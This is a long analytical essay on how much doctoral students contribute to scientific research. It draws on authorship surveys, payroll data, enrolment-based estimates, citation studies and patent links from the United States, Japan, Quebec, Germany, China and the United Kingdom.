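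In the English version, Igami and colleagues report at least one student on 54.4% of 2,568 papers, but this figure combines both countries and includes highly cited papers as well as ordinary ones. The American figure of 54.3% comes from the Japanese version. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the share among ordinary Japanese papers was higher, at 57.2%.

The 43% is calculated from the Japanese version, which lists how many papers had each combination of senior researchers, postdocs, doctoral students and other students. Neither version states the figure itself. Adding up the combinations that include a doctoral student gives 42.7% for the United States and 34.2% for Japan. Both are minimums, because the questionnaire covered at most six authors per paper and would have missed some students in large teams. The undercount should be small, since at least three-quarters of the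 ordinary papers had six authors or fewer.

This American share of papers with a doctoral student among the authors is higher than the roughly 30% that Larivière found in Quebec's natural sciences at about the same time. Some of the difference arises because the survey left out single-author papers. If it had included them, and students had written none of them, the American share would have been about 39%. Larivière could also identify only students enrolled in Quebec, while survey respondents could report a doctoral student at any university. These differences make it hard to say whether American students really took part in a larger share of papers.

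Students seem to have led somewhat more than half of the papers they were on. The Japanese version leaves out single-author papers, which raises the share of American papers led by a student to 31.8%. Students appeared on 54.3% of papers with more than one author. This estimate is approximate, because students may have been more common on papers that list authors by contribution.

### What first authors contributed

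A student can be first author after carrying out someone else's plan. The American survey has some evidence on how often this happens, because it asked how much the young researchers on a paper (students and postdocs together) had contributed to managing the project.

For papers with at least one young researcher, Igami and colleagues used these answers to estimate how likely a young researcher was to be first author. The estimate was 47% when young researchers had contributed nothing to changes in the research protocol (the plan for carrying out the study) and 90% when they had contributed a great deal. For suggesting the project, the corresponding estimates were 59% and 84%.

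Young lead authors therefore often helped to decide how the research was done. But the lower figures show that many did not, and presumably became first author by doing most of the experiments or analysis. The ratings may also exaggerate the connection between being first author and helping to make these decisions, because they came from senior authors, who usually decide the author order and may remember a first author's ideas better than a third author's.

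Young researchers born abroad were also more likely to lead. On American papers, the estimated chance that a young researcher was first author rose from 50% if none of the young authors were foreign-born to 70% if all of them were. On Japanese papers, it rose from 40% to 66%. Igami and colleagues see this as a sign that foreign-born researchers make an important contribution beyond extra labour. Selection could also explain it, since moving abroad for a research post takes ability and determination.

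Black and Stephan found a similar pattern for students alone, although they had to guess the students' origins from their names. They classified almost 60% of the graduate students who were first authors in *Science* as foreign, compared with about 40% of all graduate students on papers with fewer than ten authors. This is weak evidence, because there were only 41 student first authors and some people with Chinese or Hispanic names are American citizens.

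### First-author papers per student

The share of papers that students lead depends partly on how much everyone else publishes. Counting papers per student avoids this problem. *Dispelling the myth* (Mather, Rowell and colleagues, 2024) does this for 418 people who graduated between 2011 and 2016 from three doctoral programmes at Harvard Medical School (biological and biomedical sciences, neuroscience, and immunology). Of them, 57 took an MD-PhD, which combines a medical degree with a doctorate, and the rest took only a doctorate.

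| Graduates | Papers from the doctorate | As first author | Years to the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD only | 4.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| MD-PhD | 4.9 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

The figures are averages per graduate. Mather and colleagues examined whether the shorter research period made MD-PhD students less productive, and found no significant difference in the number of papers. They point out that these students complete some of their coursework and try out laboratories during medical school, before their doctoral period officially begins.

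Both groups were first author on about a third of their papers. A typical graduate with a PhD alone therefore led one or two projects in six years and had a smaller part in about three others. The total of 4.7 papers is a better measure of how much students collaborate than of how many studies they complete themselves.

First-author papers are also easier to add up across students, because two students rarely share first authorship of a paper. The 418 graduates therefore led about 670 different papers, or slightly fewer if some papers had joint first authors. Their combined total of almost 2,000 papers counts many papers more than once if students in the same laboratory often published together.

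Mather and colleagues collected the publications in January 2021, at least four years after each student had graduated, so they should have caught most papers that took a long time to appear. But they included only people who had finished, and they left out 89 of the 507 graduates because their records were incomplete. The students were also at Harvard Medical School, one of the best-funded places in the world for biomedical research. A student elsewhere, or in a field with smaller teams, could have a very different record.

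### Publication rules in China

The counts from *Science* and the Japan–US survey cover papers about twenty years old, and neither includes China. According to Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges*, 612,500 people were studying for doctorates in China in 2023, 10% more than the year before. That is nearly twice the number of doctoral students in science, engineering and health in the United States, though the Chinese figure covers all fields.

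Chinese students also have a strong reason to be first authors. In *Publish and flourish*, Quan, Shu and colleagues (2023) studied the publication requirements of doctoral programmes at 164 Chinese universities. Many programmes require students to publish as first author, before they can receive the degree, in a journal covered by the Science Citation Index, which is part of Web of Science.

Such a rule probably raises the share of papers with a student as first author, but Quan and colleagues studied the requirements, not author lists, so they do not show by how much. The rule may also make first authorship a less reliable sign of who did the work, if supervisors give first place to students who need one more paper to graduate. Students who get no credit towards the degree for second authorship also have less reason to help with other people's projects. A high share of student lead authors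 in China could therefore partly reflect graduation requirements, and would not by itself show that Chinese students do more of the research than students in Japan or the United States.

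## How much output would be lost without doctoral students?

Doctoral students are listed as authors on about 30% of Quebec's papers in the sciences, but this share doesn't measure how much research would be lost without them, because an author list doesn't show what would have happened if a student had been absent. A student's *counterfactual contribution* is the research that nobody would have done without the student, or that others would have done later or worse.

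Counting a student's papers can overstate how much output would be lost without the student. The supervisor might have hired a postdoc with the same money and got the same results. The supervisor may also have supplied the idea and could have given it to someone else. Supervision takes time that the supervisor could have spent on research. The count can also understate the loss if the student helped with papers without being named as an author.

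Suppose a student is an author of two papers in a year. Without the student, a technician would have completed one of them, and the professor, with nobody to supervise, would have finished half of another paper. The student also saved a colleague's paper by repairing an instrument, but was not listed as an author. The student's counterfactual contribution is 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 papers. With slightly different assumptions, it could be close to zero or as high as three.

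### Who does which tasks

Graduate students made up half of the technical staff in the 415 nanotechnology-related laboratories mentioned earlier. If they left and nobody replaced them, these laboratories would do far fewer experiments. Whether others could replace them depends partly on why professors hire students. Black and Stephan write that students are cheap, grants for them are easier to get than grants for staff scientists, their short stays make staffing flexible, and they bring new ideas. Only the last reason is about the quality of the work. The others depend on wages and funding rules, which a government could change.

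Some successful laboratories already rely mainly on postdocs. Susan Lindquist's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had twenty postdocs and seven graduate students. That was unusual even at MIT, where her colleagues in biochemistry and biophysics averaged 6.3 graduate students and 5.25 postdocs.

Gemme and Gingras's survey in Quebec showed that students also rarely choose their projects alone. This is weaker evidence against the students' importance than it may seem, because helping to define a project can mean anything from supplying the whole idea to narrowing down a student's proposal. A professor with a good idea but nobody free to work on it may also never publish anything about it.

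Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, studied the division of tasks on a much larger scale. They used the contribution statements of 89,575 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, in which authors report what each of them did. They took the 25 most common activities and grouped those that the same people tended to report together. This produced three roles:

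- **Lead:** conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing
- **Direct support:** preparing materials, collecting data, performing experiments and analysing results
- **Indirect support:** providing resources, discussing, commenting and editing

About 40% of the authors on a typical paper had a lead role. The statements don't record which authors were doctoral students. The "support" authors are not simply the students, since a student who ran all the experiments and also wrote the paper counts as a lead author.

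Even if a study identified which contributors were students, researchers could not infer from the students' tasks how much output would be lost without them. A paper that relies on data could not exist if nobody collected it, but several colleagues might have been able to do so. The person who thought of the question may have done an afternoon's work that nobody else would have done.

Xu and colleagues also studied teams in which a small part of the team leads and the rest support. They trained a program to estimate roles from other information about authors and applied it to 16.4 million papers. In these teams, lead authors published more and supporting authors published less. This held when they compared the same person in different teams, though they caution that the relationship may not be causal. If it is, some of what supporting students contribute ends up in their professors' publication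 records.

### Work without authorship

Publication databases list only the people named as authors. In *Women are credited less in science than men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) compared author lists with payrolls to find team members who were not named. They used records from 57 campuses of 20 American universities, which together account for over 40% of the country's academic research spending. They defined a team as a principal investigator and everyone paid from the same grants between 2013 and 2016. They linked the 128,859 people in the resulting 9,778 teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents from 2014 to 2016.

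| Position | Share of people on the payroll | Share of them who appeared on any article or patent | Share of all people who appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14.9% | 45.7% | 40% |
| Postdoc | 8.6% | 25.2% | 13% |
| Graduate student | 24.2% | 18.7% | 27% |
| Research staff | 35.4% | 8.6% | 18% |
| Undergraduate | 17.0% | 2.6% | 3% |

The last column follows from the other two. Graduate students were 24% of the workforce and about 27% of the people named as authors or inventors.

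More than 80% of the graduate students were not named on any publication, but that does not mean they all did publishable work without credit. The study covers only three years of publications, so a student who joined a team in 2015 and published in 2017 is counted as never having been named. Others worked on projects that failed, and some were probably master's students who stayed briefly. In the European countries that DOC-TRACK studied, most people who completed a doctorate published something during or after it.

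The difference between women and men is better evidence of missing credit. Among graduate students, 15.0% of women were named on a document, compared with 21.4% of men. Part of this gap could arise because women and men work in different fields or on projects that publish at different rates. Ross and colleagues therefore compared people in the same team, with the same job title and a similar number of days worked. Across all positions, women were still 13% less likely to be an author of any given article from their team. A gap remained for graduate students when the researchers analysed each position separately.

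If women and men in these teams contributed equally, some women went uncredited for work that earned men authorship. The payrolls don't record what each person did, so they can't be used to check whether contributions were equal. The authorship gap between women and men also doesn't measure how much student work goes uncredited in total, because a team that leaves out deserving women and men at the same rate would have no gap.

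Ross and colleagues also surveyed 28,000 scientists. Of the 2,660 who replied, 43% of women and 38% of men said that colleagues had left them off a paper to which they had contributed. These figures cover whole careers, not just the doctorate. Only about one in ten replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Among those who gave a reason for being left off, 25% of women and 38% of men said their contribution had not justified authorship. But the survey included only people who had published at least once, so it missed former students who never became authors, some of whom may have lost the most credit.

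The payrolls similarly leave out students who worked unpaid or lived on a fellowship, since neither group drew wages from the team's grants.

### What happens when enrolment changes

One way to avoid the problem of credit is to ignore author lists and ask whether a department's total output rises when it has more students. The total includes papers that students helped with but weren't named on, and it falls if professors write less because they are supervising. But simply comparing large and small departments would be misleading, because talented professors and good equipment attract students and also increase output. A department that hires a talented professor may therefore gain both students and papers.

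Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012), in *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, looked for changes in enrolment that had nothing to do with the departments themselves. They found them in the countries that students came from. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument: it changes the supposed cause, here enrolment, and should affect the outcome only through that cause. As Stuen and colleagues explain in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they proceeded as follows:

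1. They counted doctoral students by region of origin in 23 science and engineering fields at 100 American research universities, from 1973 to 1998. Each field at each university, such as chemical engineering at Stanford, was treated as a department.
2. They collected events abroad that changed how many people could study in the United States, or wanted to. These were changes in income per person, restrictions on leaving to study, and the number of students in higher education outside the United States. China, for example, lifted all its restrictions on study in America in 1984 and brought some back in 1989.
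3. They combined each event with a department's past enrolment from that region. A department that had often taken Chinese students should gain more of them when China opens up than one that had taken hardly any.
4. They used these combinations to predict each department's enrolment. The predictions leave out changes that came from the department, such as the arrival of a famous professor.
5. They compared predicted enrolment with the number of papers that had at least one author in the department, and with the citations to those papers.

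For American students, the outside influence was unemployment, both nationally and by region, since more people may choose to study when jobs are scarce.

The last step estimates an equation of roughly this form:

papers = *a* × foreign students + *b* × American students + *c* × research spending + the department's usual level + trends

Here *a* and *b* are the extra papers per student in a year. Including the department's usual level removes lasting differences between departments, so Stanford is not compared directly with a weaker university. The trends allow output to grow at different rates in different fields and universities.

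In an invented example, a chemistry department with long-standing links to China gains six students after China lifts its restrictions, while a second chemistry department gains one. The first department's annual output then rises by eight papers and the second's by three. Chemistry may have been growing everywhere, which would raise both figures, so only the difference between them counts. The first department gained five more students than the second and published five more additional papers a year, or one per student.

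The actual estimates were close to that:

| | Per extra foreign student | Per extra American student | Department average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 0.97 | 0.84 | 44.1 |
| Citations per year | 33.4 | 45.3 | 1,400.2 |

The differences between foreign and American students were too small to distinguish from chance. The average department had 46.8 students, so adding one student increased enrollment by about 2.1%. This raised the number of papers by 1.9% to 2.2%, so output grew roughly in proportion to the number of students.

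The two decimal places overstate how precise the estimates are. An earlier version, Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2010), gave a range of 0.5 to 1.7 extra articles per foreign student. It also found that foreign students added significantly more than Americans, and concluded that a 10% fall in the foreign share of students would reduce output by 5–6%. By the later estimates, replacing that many foreign students with Americans would reduce an average department's output of papers by less than 1%. Both versions support an effect of very roughly one paper per student per year, but neither is a good basis for claims about whether foreign or American students are more productive.

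### Did the events abroad affect output only through students?

The estimates are correct only if the events abroad affected a department's output through its doctoral students and in no other way. That assumption is impossible to prove, but some threats to it are more serious than others.

An American policy that coincided with a foreign event is a minor threat to the estimates. In 1980, for example, the Bayh–Dole Act made it easier for universities to patent the results of federally funded research, at about the time that China was opening up. The law would distort the estimates only if it changed publishing most in the departments that had recruited many Chinese students, which Stuen and colleagues consider unlikely.

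Other researchers from the same countries are a bigger problem for this estimate. When a government lets doctoral students go abroad, it may also let postdocs and visiting scientists go, and they may choose departments where they already know people. Stuen and colleagues describe controlling for research spending but not for the number of postdocs or visitors. If postdocs and visitors arrived with the students, some of the 0.97 papers were theirs, not the students'.

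Rising incomes abroad could have a similar effect. A region that becomes richer can send more students to America, but it can also spend more on its own laboratories, whose researchers may then write more papers with the American departments they have links to. These papers would raise those departments' counts even if no student was involved.

The unemployment figures seem weaker still, because a regional recession can cut a state university's budget while raising the number of applicants. Controlling for research spending deals with part of this problem, but a university in financial trouble may also stop hiring professors or give existing ones more teaching, which could make the estimate for American students too low.

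The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The Harvard biomedical graduates described earlier published roughly 0.8 papers a year, and some of those papers probably had several students as authors. An effect of 0.97 papers on the whole department would be high for such students, unless they also helped with many papers without becoming authors. The two groups differ in field and period, so the comparison doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, but postdocs or visitors may account for some of the effect.

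The method accounts well for differences in the quality of professors, because it compares each department with its own past and uses only enrolment changes that began abroad. However, it cannot separate the effect of student numbers from that of student ability, because events abroad change both. Stuen and colleagues tested this by separating events that made more people able to pay for a degree, such as a rise in incomes, from events that did not affect ability to pay. The first group may have let in weaker applicants. The estimated number of papers per foreign student was about twice as high with the second group, and the number of citations was 57% higher. How much a department gains from an extra student therefore depends on the student's ability.

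The figures also apply to the department, not to science as a whole. A paper by authors in two departments counts once for each, so adding up the departments' gains overstates the national gain. A foreign student who could not go to the United States might have done research in Canada or at home, so the world might have lost few of the papers that America would have lost.

### Larger groups and more productive professors

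Professors with larger research groups tend to publish more, but this could be because better researchers attract more people. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) examined this in 183 fields and found that researcher quality differed with group size in 59 of them. In those fields, any link between group size and productivity might be due to quality.

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) asked why professors at prestigious American universities publish so much. They combined employment, publication and survey data on more than 78,000 professors at 262 universities. Prestigious universities had more funded graduate students and postdocs, and their professors led larger groups. These professors published more papers, mainly in disciplines where group members usually publish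 together.

Two further results make it less likely that talent explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that professors at more prestigious universities did not publish substantially more papers without their group members, although they should have if they were simply better researchers. Individual students and postdocs there did not publish substantially more than their counterparts elsewhere either, and the main difference was the number of people in each group.

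Zhang and colleagues also studied professors who changed universities. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) reports that they matched 778 mid-career researchers in pairs. In each pair, one researcher moved to a place with more available labour and the other to a place with less. This is more convincing than comparing professors who stayed where they were, because researchers who move take any lasting differences in talent with them.

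Professors do not move at random, though. An elite university is likely to recruit someone whose best work is about to appear, and it usually offers other resources as well as students. In a survey that Black and Stephan cite, American universities gave senior chemists an average of about $984,000 to set up a laboratory, so if a professor publishes more after moving, part of the increase may come from new equipment. Professors with large groups may also give up their own projects to work on the group's, in which case the number of papers they write alone is a poor measure of their ability.

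A large group can be a result of success as well as a cause of it. Zhang described this to Physics World as a feedback loop, in which large groups write many papers, win bigger grants and use the money to hire more people. Comparing group size and output at a single point in time will therefore overstate how much output one more person adds.

The study separates labour from talent better than Stuen and colleagues could, but it doesn't separate students from postdocs. It also measures the productivity of professors, which can rise without any change in total output. Suppose every group member produces one paper a year, with their professor as a co-author. If one professor has five group members and another has ten, they publish five and ten papers. If three people move from the first group to the second, the professors publish two and thirteen, but the total is still fifteen.

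Placing more doctoral students at elite universities may not produce more science. If research group members publish about as much at other universities, an additional student should add a similar number of papers at either.

### Losing one student and losing all of them

Multiplying the estimate for one student by the number of students overstates how much output would be lost. At 0.84 to 0.97 papers each, the 46.8 students in an average department would account for between 39 and 45 papers a year, out of a total of 44. Professors, postdocs and staff scientists would then produce almost nothing by themselves, which is false, since many of the American papers in Igami and colleagues' survey had no student.

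The estimates describe small changes in enrolment, so multiplying them by the total number of students doesn't show how much output would be lost without any. A department that loses one student usually keeps the same professors, equipment and plans, but one that lost every student would have to reorganise and would presumably hire other people.

According to Black and Stephan's figures, six graduate students, the average in the nanotechnology laboratories, cost about $222,000 a year at 2007 prices, enough to pay for 4.3 postdocs. A laboratory that replaced its students with postdocs would therefore lose no output if each postdoc produced about 1.4 times as much as a student. In the life sciences, where supplies cost around $18,000 a year for each member of the laboratory, the required ratio falls to about 1.3, because a smaller group also uses fewer supplies.

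Postdocs could quite plausibly reach that level, since they have more experience and need less supervision. In Ross and colleagues' payroll data, postdocs were 1.35 times as likely as graduate students to appear on an article or patent, although this compares how many of them published, not how much. A single laboratory that can find enough postdocs could lose little output by doing without students.

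Professors would also save some time, but probably not all the time they spend running a group, because a group of postdocs needs grants and reports too. In a 2006 survey that Black and Stephan cite, American scientists spent 42% of their research time on forms and meetings, and hiring was among the most burdensome tasks. Professors might even have less time for research, because doctoral students often work as teaching assistants and someone would have to take over their classes.

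Replacing students with postdocs would be much harder for a whole country, because every postdoc was once a doctoral student. The United States could recruit more postdocs from abroad for a while. About 60% of its postdocs were on temporary visas when Black and Stephan wrote, though some had earned their doctorates there. If universities everywhere stopped training doctoral students, laboratories would run out of new postdocs within a few years.

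## How often is doctoral students' work cited and built on?

A count of the papers that universities would lose without doctoral students gives every paper equal weight, however useful it is. Losing these papers would matter less if other researchers mostly ignored them. Citations are one sign of whether anyone has used a paper. Patents are another, because they list earlier research relevant to an invention.

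### Student papers in Quebec

Larivière compared the field-normalised citation scores of Quebec papers with and without a doctoral student among their authors. He counted all citations since publication except self-citations, in which authors cite their own earlier work. Excluding these makes the comparison fairer, because student papers had longer author lists and so more people who might cite them later.

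In the thesis *A bibliometric analysis of Quebec's PhD students' contribution* (2010), Larivière found that papers with a doctoral student as an author received significantly fewer citations than other papers when all fields were combined. Student papers had significantly higher citation scores in the natural sciences and engineering, but lower scores in health, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities.

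Larivière suggests that theoretical work takes maturity and a wide knowledge of earlier research, which come with age. He thinks empirical work depends more on technical skill and curiosity, which doctoral students usually have. Two older studies of experimental physics that he reviews fit this idea. Shinn (1988) concluded from observing a physics laboratory that junior researchers' results were more valuable than senior researchers' because they were more precise and could often settle controversies. Walford (1983) found that physics students made a significant, though often technical, contribution.

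The results in health fit this explanation poorly, because medical research is mostly empirical, yet student papers in health had lower citation scores than other health papers. The natural sciences also include much theory, so the four groups of fields do not divide neatly into theoretical and empirical ones. A better test would compare students' theoretical and empirical papers within a single field. Youth alone does not explain the low scores either, because younger professors in Quebec had higher scores than older ones.

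Another explanation in the thesis is that readers may have overlooked student papers because their authors were unknown. This could be why the papers received fewer citations, if they did, despite appearing in journals with a higher average impact factor, which measures how many citations a journal's recent papers receive. Larivière sees this as a possible case of the Matthew effect, the tendency to give famous scientists more credit. But nearly all student papers in health and the natural sciences had several authors, probably including the supervisor in most cases, so few had only unknown authors. A preference for famous names should also have lowered student papers' scores in the natural sciences, but they scored higher than other papers there.

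Larivière's scoring method may account for part of the gap. He included review articles, which summarise earlier research and are usually cited more than reports of new results, without adjusting for the difference. Students probably write fewer reviews, since early-career authors appeared less often on reviews than on research articles in the marine science journals that Smoliński and colleagues studied. If the same was true of students in Quebec, their papers would score lower overall even if their research articles were cited as often as anyone else's.

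The comparison also understates any difference that students make, because some papers in the comparison group must have had doctoral students from outside Quebec as authors.

### Ordinary papers and the most cited 1%

Igami and colleagues surveyed authors in Japan and the United States, sampling the most cited 1% of papers in each field separately from ordinary ones. Their survey helps show who leads the most influential research, which an average score does not. The table shows who led the American university papers that listed their authors in order of contribution.

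| Field | Ordinary papers | Led by a student | Led by a postdoc | Top 1% papers | Led by a student | Led by a postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 298 | 37.9% | 15.4% | 129 | 38.0% | 18.6% |
| Life sciences | 177 | 33.3% | 27.1% | 59 | 13.6% | 50.8% |
| Medicine | 131 | 10.7% | 14.5% | 73 | 2.7% | 26.0% |
| All natural sciences | 606 | 30.7% | 18.6% | 261 | 22.6% | 28.0% |

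Overall, students led a smaller share of the highly cited papers, and postdocs led a larger one. In the physical sciences, however, the students' share was no lower. About one percentage point of the overall drop arose because medicine made up more of the highly cited sample, and the rest came from lower student shares within the life sciences and medicine.

The percentages for these two fields are based on very few papers. Students led eight of the 59 highly cited papers in the life sciences and two of the 73 in medicine. If they had led highly cited papers as often as ordinary ones, they would have led about twenty in the life sciences and eight in medicine. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in the life sciences, but it could plausibly explain the difference in medicine.

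The Japanese results support the same interpretation. In the life sciences, students led 34.1% of ordinary papers but 19.7% of the 66 highly cited ones. In the physical sciences, they led 22.3% of ordinary papers and 18.4% of highly cited ones. In medicine, they led a slightly larger share of highly cited papers (20.0%) than of ordinary ones (18.3%), though there were only 50 highly cited papers.

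These figures are shares of lead authors, not the chances that a student's paper will become highly cited. If American universities published 100,000 natural science papers, with 1,000 of them in the most-cited 1%, students would lead 226 of those 1,000 and about 30,400 of the other 99,000. About 0.7% of student-led papers would then be in the top group, compared with 1.5% of postdoc-led papers. A student-led paper is therefore about half as likely to reach the top group as a postdoc-led one. This ratio is more informative than the percentages, because American university papers probably reach the top 1% more often than the example assumes.

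The gap is probably smaller for doctoral students alone, because the table also includes master's students and undergraduates. In the American data, master's students and undergraduates held 4.8% of the author places on ordinary papers but only 2.1% on highly cited ones. Doctoral students held about the same share of both, at 14.4% and 14.6%.

If doctoral students led about 23% of ordinary papers, as estimated earlier, the same calculation gives about 20% for highly cited ones, a fall of about three percentage points rather than eight.

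Igami and colleagues also estimated how a paper's chance of being in the top 10% by citations for its field and year changed when one characteristic of its team changed and the others stayed the same. They used 1,824 ordinary papers from both countries and counted citations up to the end of 2011.

| Change in the team | Change in the chance of being in the top 10% |
|---|---|
| Share of students among the authors rises from 0% to 100% | +2.2 percentage points, not clearly different from zero |
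| Share of postdocs among the authors rises from 0% to 100% | +5.9 points, weak evidence |
| Number of authors doubles | about +4 points |
| Domestic team includes someone born abroad | +3.9 points |
| Team includes a foreign institution | +4.1 points |

The last two rows compare these teams with domestic teams that had no foreign-born authors.

Replacing one senior researcher with a student on a five-author paper is a more realistic change than going from no students to only students. It raises the student share by 20 percentage points and changes the estimated chance of reaching the top 10% by less than half a percentage point. Allowing for sampling error, the true change in that chance could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +1.4 points, which is small at either end.

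The evidence in this analysis that postdocs do better than students is also weak, because both estimates are imprecise. The regression left out the top 1% of papers, so it does not contradict the finding that students less often lead the most cited work in the life sciences. Students may make no difference to the citations of a typical paper and still seldom lead the most cited ones.

### Reasons for the gaps other than ability

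Student papers differ from other papers in several ways that affect citations, and these differences could produce a citation gap even if students were as able as their colleagues. Larivière's results allow two of these differences to be compared with the citation scores.

| Field in Quebec | Student papers' citation scores | Number of authors on student papers | Foreign co-authors on student papers |
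|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences and engineering | Higher | Higher | Less common |
| Health | Lower | Higher | Less common |
| Social sciences | Lower | Higher | Less common |
| Arts and humanities | Lower | Higher | Not less common |

Papers with more authors tend to receive more citations. This may help explain why student papers did well in the natural sciences and engineering, where they had over ten more authors on average than other papers. But it cannot explain the low scores in the other fields, because student papers had more authors there too.

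The lack of foreign co-authors could explain some of the low scores in health and the social sciences. Larivière suggests that supervisors may not give students international projects, or that students do not yet have contacts abroad. But the effect is probably small. If student papers had a foreign institution 20 percentage points less often than other papers, their chance of reaching the top 10% would be only 0.8 points lower, based on the estimate from the Japan–US survey. Foreign co-authors also do not explain the results in the natural sciences, where student papers had fewer of them but received more citations.

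How professors assign projects may matter more. In Igami and colleagues' survey, postdocs were more likely to be on projects that built on recent literature, a sign of a fast-moving topic, and students on projects that built on older work. Postdocs were also about eleven percentage points more likely to be on a project if the team had been seriously worried that competitors would publish first, but this worry made no clear difference for students. Igami and colleagues suggest that students work on more established topics because they are still learning.

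An invented example shows how much the assignment of topics could affect citations. A professor's papers on fast-moving topics receive 30 citations on average and her papers on established topics receive 10, whoever does the work. She assigns postdocs to fast-moving topics 70% of the time and students 30% of the time. The postdocs' papers average 24 citations and the students' papers 16, even though both groups do equally good work.

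Professors may choose postdocs for competitive projects because postdocs have more experience and can work faster. Part of the gap would then reflect a real difference in skill, though that difference may disappear as students gain experience.

A supervisor's fame could also raise citations to postdocs' work, if well-known professors attract more postdocs. Comparing students and postdocs who worked for the same professor would remove this advantage, but neither Larivière nor Igami and colleagues made that comparison.

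Differences between students seem to have little effect on how many citations each paper receives. In *PhD students' excellence scholarships and their relationship with research productivity*, Larivière found that Quebec students with merit scholarships published more papers than students without them, but their citation impact differed only slightly. He also found no significant difference in citations per paper between students who had finished their doctorates by 2007 and students from the same cohorts who had not. Scholarship holders should have had a clearer advantage if citations depended heavily on the student's ability, so the topic, the laboratory and the supervisor may matter more.

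### Citations of dissertations

Researchers can also cite the dissertation itself, but they do so less than they used to. Larivière, Zuccala and Archambault (2007) found that the impact of theses as sources of information had generally declined over the previous century, except between 1945 and 1975. The decline sped up after electronic theses were introduced, which led the three researchers to question whether doctoral students should still write a book-length thesis instead of a series of articles.

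This decline does not necessarily mean that people use doctoral research less. If a student publishes the same results in a journal, later researchers will probably cite the article instead of the thesis, because the article is shorter and easier to find.

Citations of dissertations are hard to count, because citation databases mainly index journals. Donner's (2021) method searches the reference lists in Scopus for entries that match a dissertation's author, year and title, allowing for small differences in wording, and adds citations from Google Books. Even after searching several databases, Kousha and Thelwall (2020) found citations to fewer than 12% of British dissertations.

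A sample from Germany covers both dissertations and the articles based on them. Researchers drew 3,000 dissertations at random from the German National Library's catalogue, half from 2004–2006 and half from 2012–2014. They kept the 1,840 in economics, sociology and political science and left out other subjects, such as management. They compared the title, abstract and, if necessary, introduction of each dissertation with those of its author's publications to see which journal articles came from it.

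| Field | Dissertations that led to a journal article | Articles per dissertation | Citations of those articles per dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 26% | 0.52 | 14.6 |
| Sociology | 11% | 0.18 | 8.7 |
| Political science | 7% | 0.10 | 1.3 |

The citation averages come from a small minority of dissertations. In economics, for example, about three-quarters of dissertations led to no article, so they contributed no citations to the average of 14.6. The citation counts are not adjusted for differences in citation rates between fields, so they are not evidence that economics students did better work than political science students.

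The rates are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted only journal articles in Scopus. A political scientist who turned a dissertation into a book or wrote for a German journal outside Scopus would count as having published nothing. But the researchers also included articles published after the student graduated, and 62% of the articles with a known date appeared after the year of the thesis defence.

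Dissertations made up of articles led to about three times as many journal articles as book-length dissertations did, after adjustment for other characteristics. Those articles also received about three times as many citations in total, although the evidence for this was weaker. The citation advantage therefore seems to come from publishing more articles rather than from more citations per article. However, the article-based dissertations themselves received 36% fewer citations in Scopus and Google Books than the book-length ones.

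Students choose the format, sometimes with their supervisors, so the format may not cause these differences. A student who wants an academic career has more reason to write articles and would probably have published more in any case.

The German sample also has some evidence on Larivière's idea that students do better at empirical work. Dissertations that used statistical tests or similar methods led to about 1.6 times as many articles as other dissertations, and those articles received more than three times as many citations in total, or about twice as many per article on average. This fits his explanation, but it may only mean that empirical articles in these fields receive more citations whoever writes them. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a comparison with professors' empirical and theoretical articles.

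An uncited dissertation can still be good research. McLeod and Weisz (2004) compared experiments in unpublished dissertations with published experiments in the same field, and found that the dissertations used stronger methods and reported smaller effects. Journals may have favoured studies with large effects. If so, the dissertations gave a more accurate picture, and a review of the journal articles alone would overestimate the effects.

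### Patents that cite doctoral research

Patents cite scientific papers as well as earlier inventions, so they show some uses of research that academic citations miss. *UK Doctoral Graduates' Contribution to Innovation* (Chen, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) linked people who completed British doctorates between 2000 and 2020 to their papers, and those papers to the European and American patents that cited them.

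They used DOC-TRACK's definition of the doctoral period and looked separately at papers from that period and later papers. The table gives the percentage of publishing graduates who had at least one paper cited in a patent.

| Field | Papers from the doctoral period | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 41.5% | 35.6% |
| Life sciences | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| Engineering | 26.4% | 20–21% |
| Physical sciences | 25% | 20–21% |

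Across these fields, patents cited the doctoral papers of about 32% of graduates who published during the doctorate. If about 70% of all graduates did so, as Chen and colleagues' regional figures suggest, the share among all graduates was roughly 22%.

Patents often cite papers that are more than a decade old, so the papers graduates published after the doctorate had had less time to be cited. Their lower percentages therefore do not show that graduates' research became less useful. Among the earliest cohorts, patents had cited the doctoral papers of about 40% of those who published. The percentages were lower for newer cohorts, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the shorter time available.

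Applicants based in the United Kingdom filed only 6.6% of the patents that cited the graduates' research. American and European companies filed most of the others. A country that pays for doctoral research may therefore receive only a small part of its benefit to industry.

A patent can also depend on a doctoral paper without citing it directly. For example, a student may describe a chemical reaction that another researcher uses to make a new material. A company may then patent a product made from that material and cite only the other researcher's paper. DOC-TRACK measured these indirect links for graduates in seven European countries by following chains of citations from papers to patents.

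If a patent cites the student's paper, the distance is zero. In the example of the new material it is one, because one other paper lies between the student's paper and the patent. Longer chains have greater distances. DOC-TRACK counted only patents filed within five years of the student's paper, so that older papers would not have an advantage when cohorts are compared. This limit misses many links, because patents often cite papers much later than that.

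Among graduates who published during the doctorate, the share with at least one paper linked directly or indirectly to a patent rose from 45–60% for 2000 graduates to 75–90% for 2018 graduates, depending on the country and field. DOC-TRACK concludes that doctoral work is becoming more valuable for invention.

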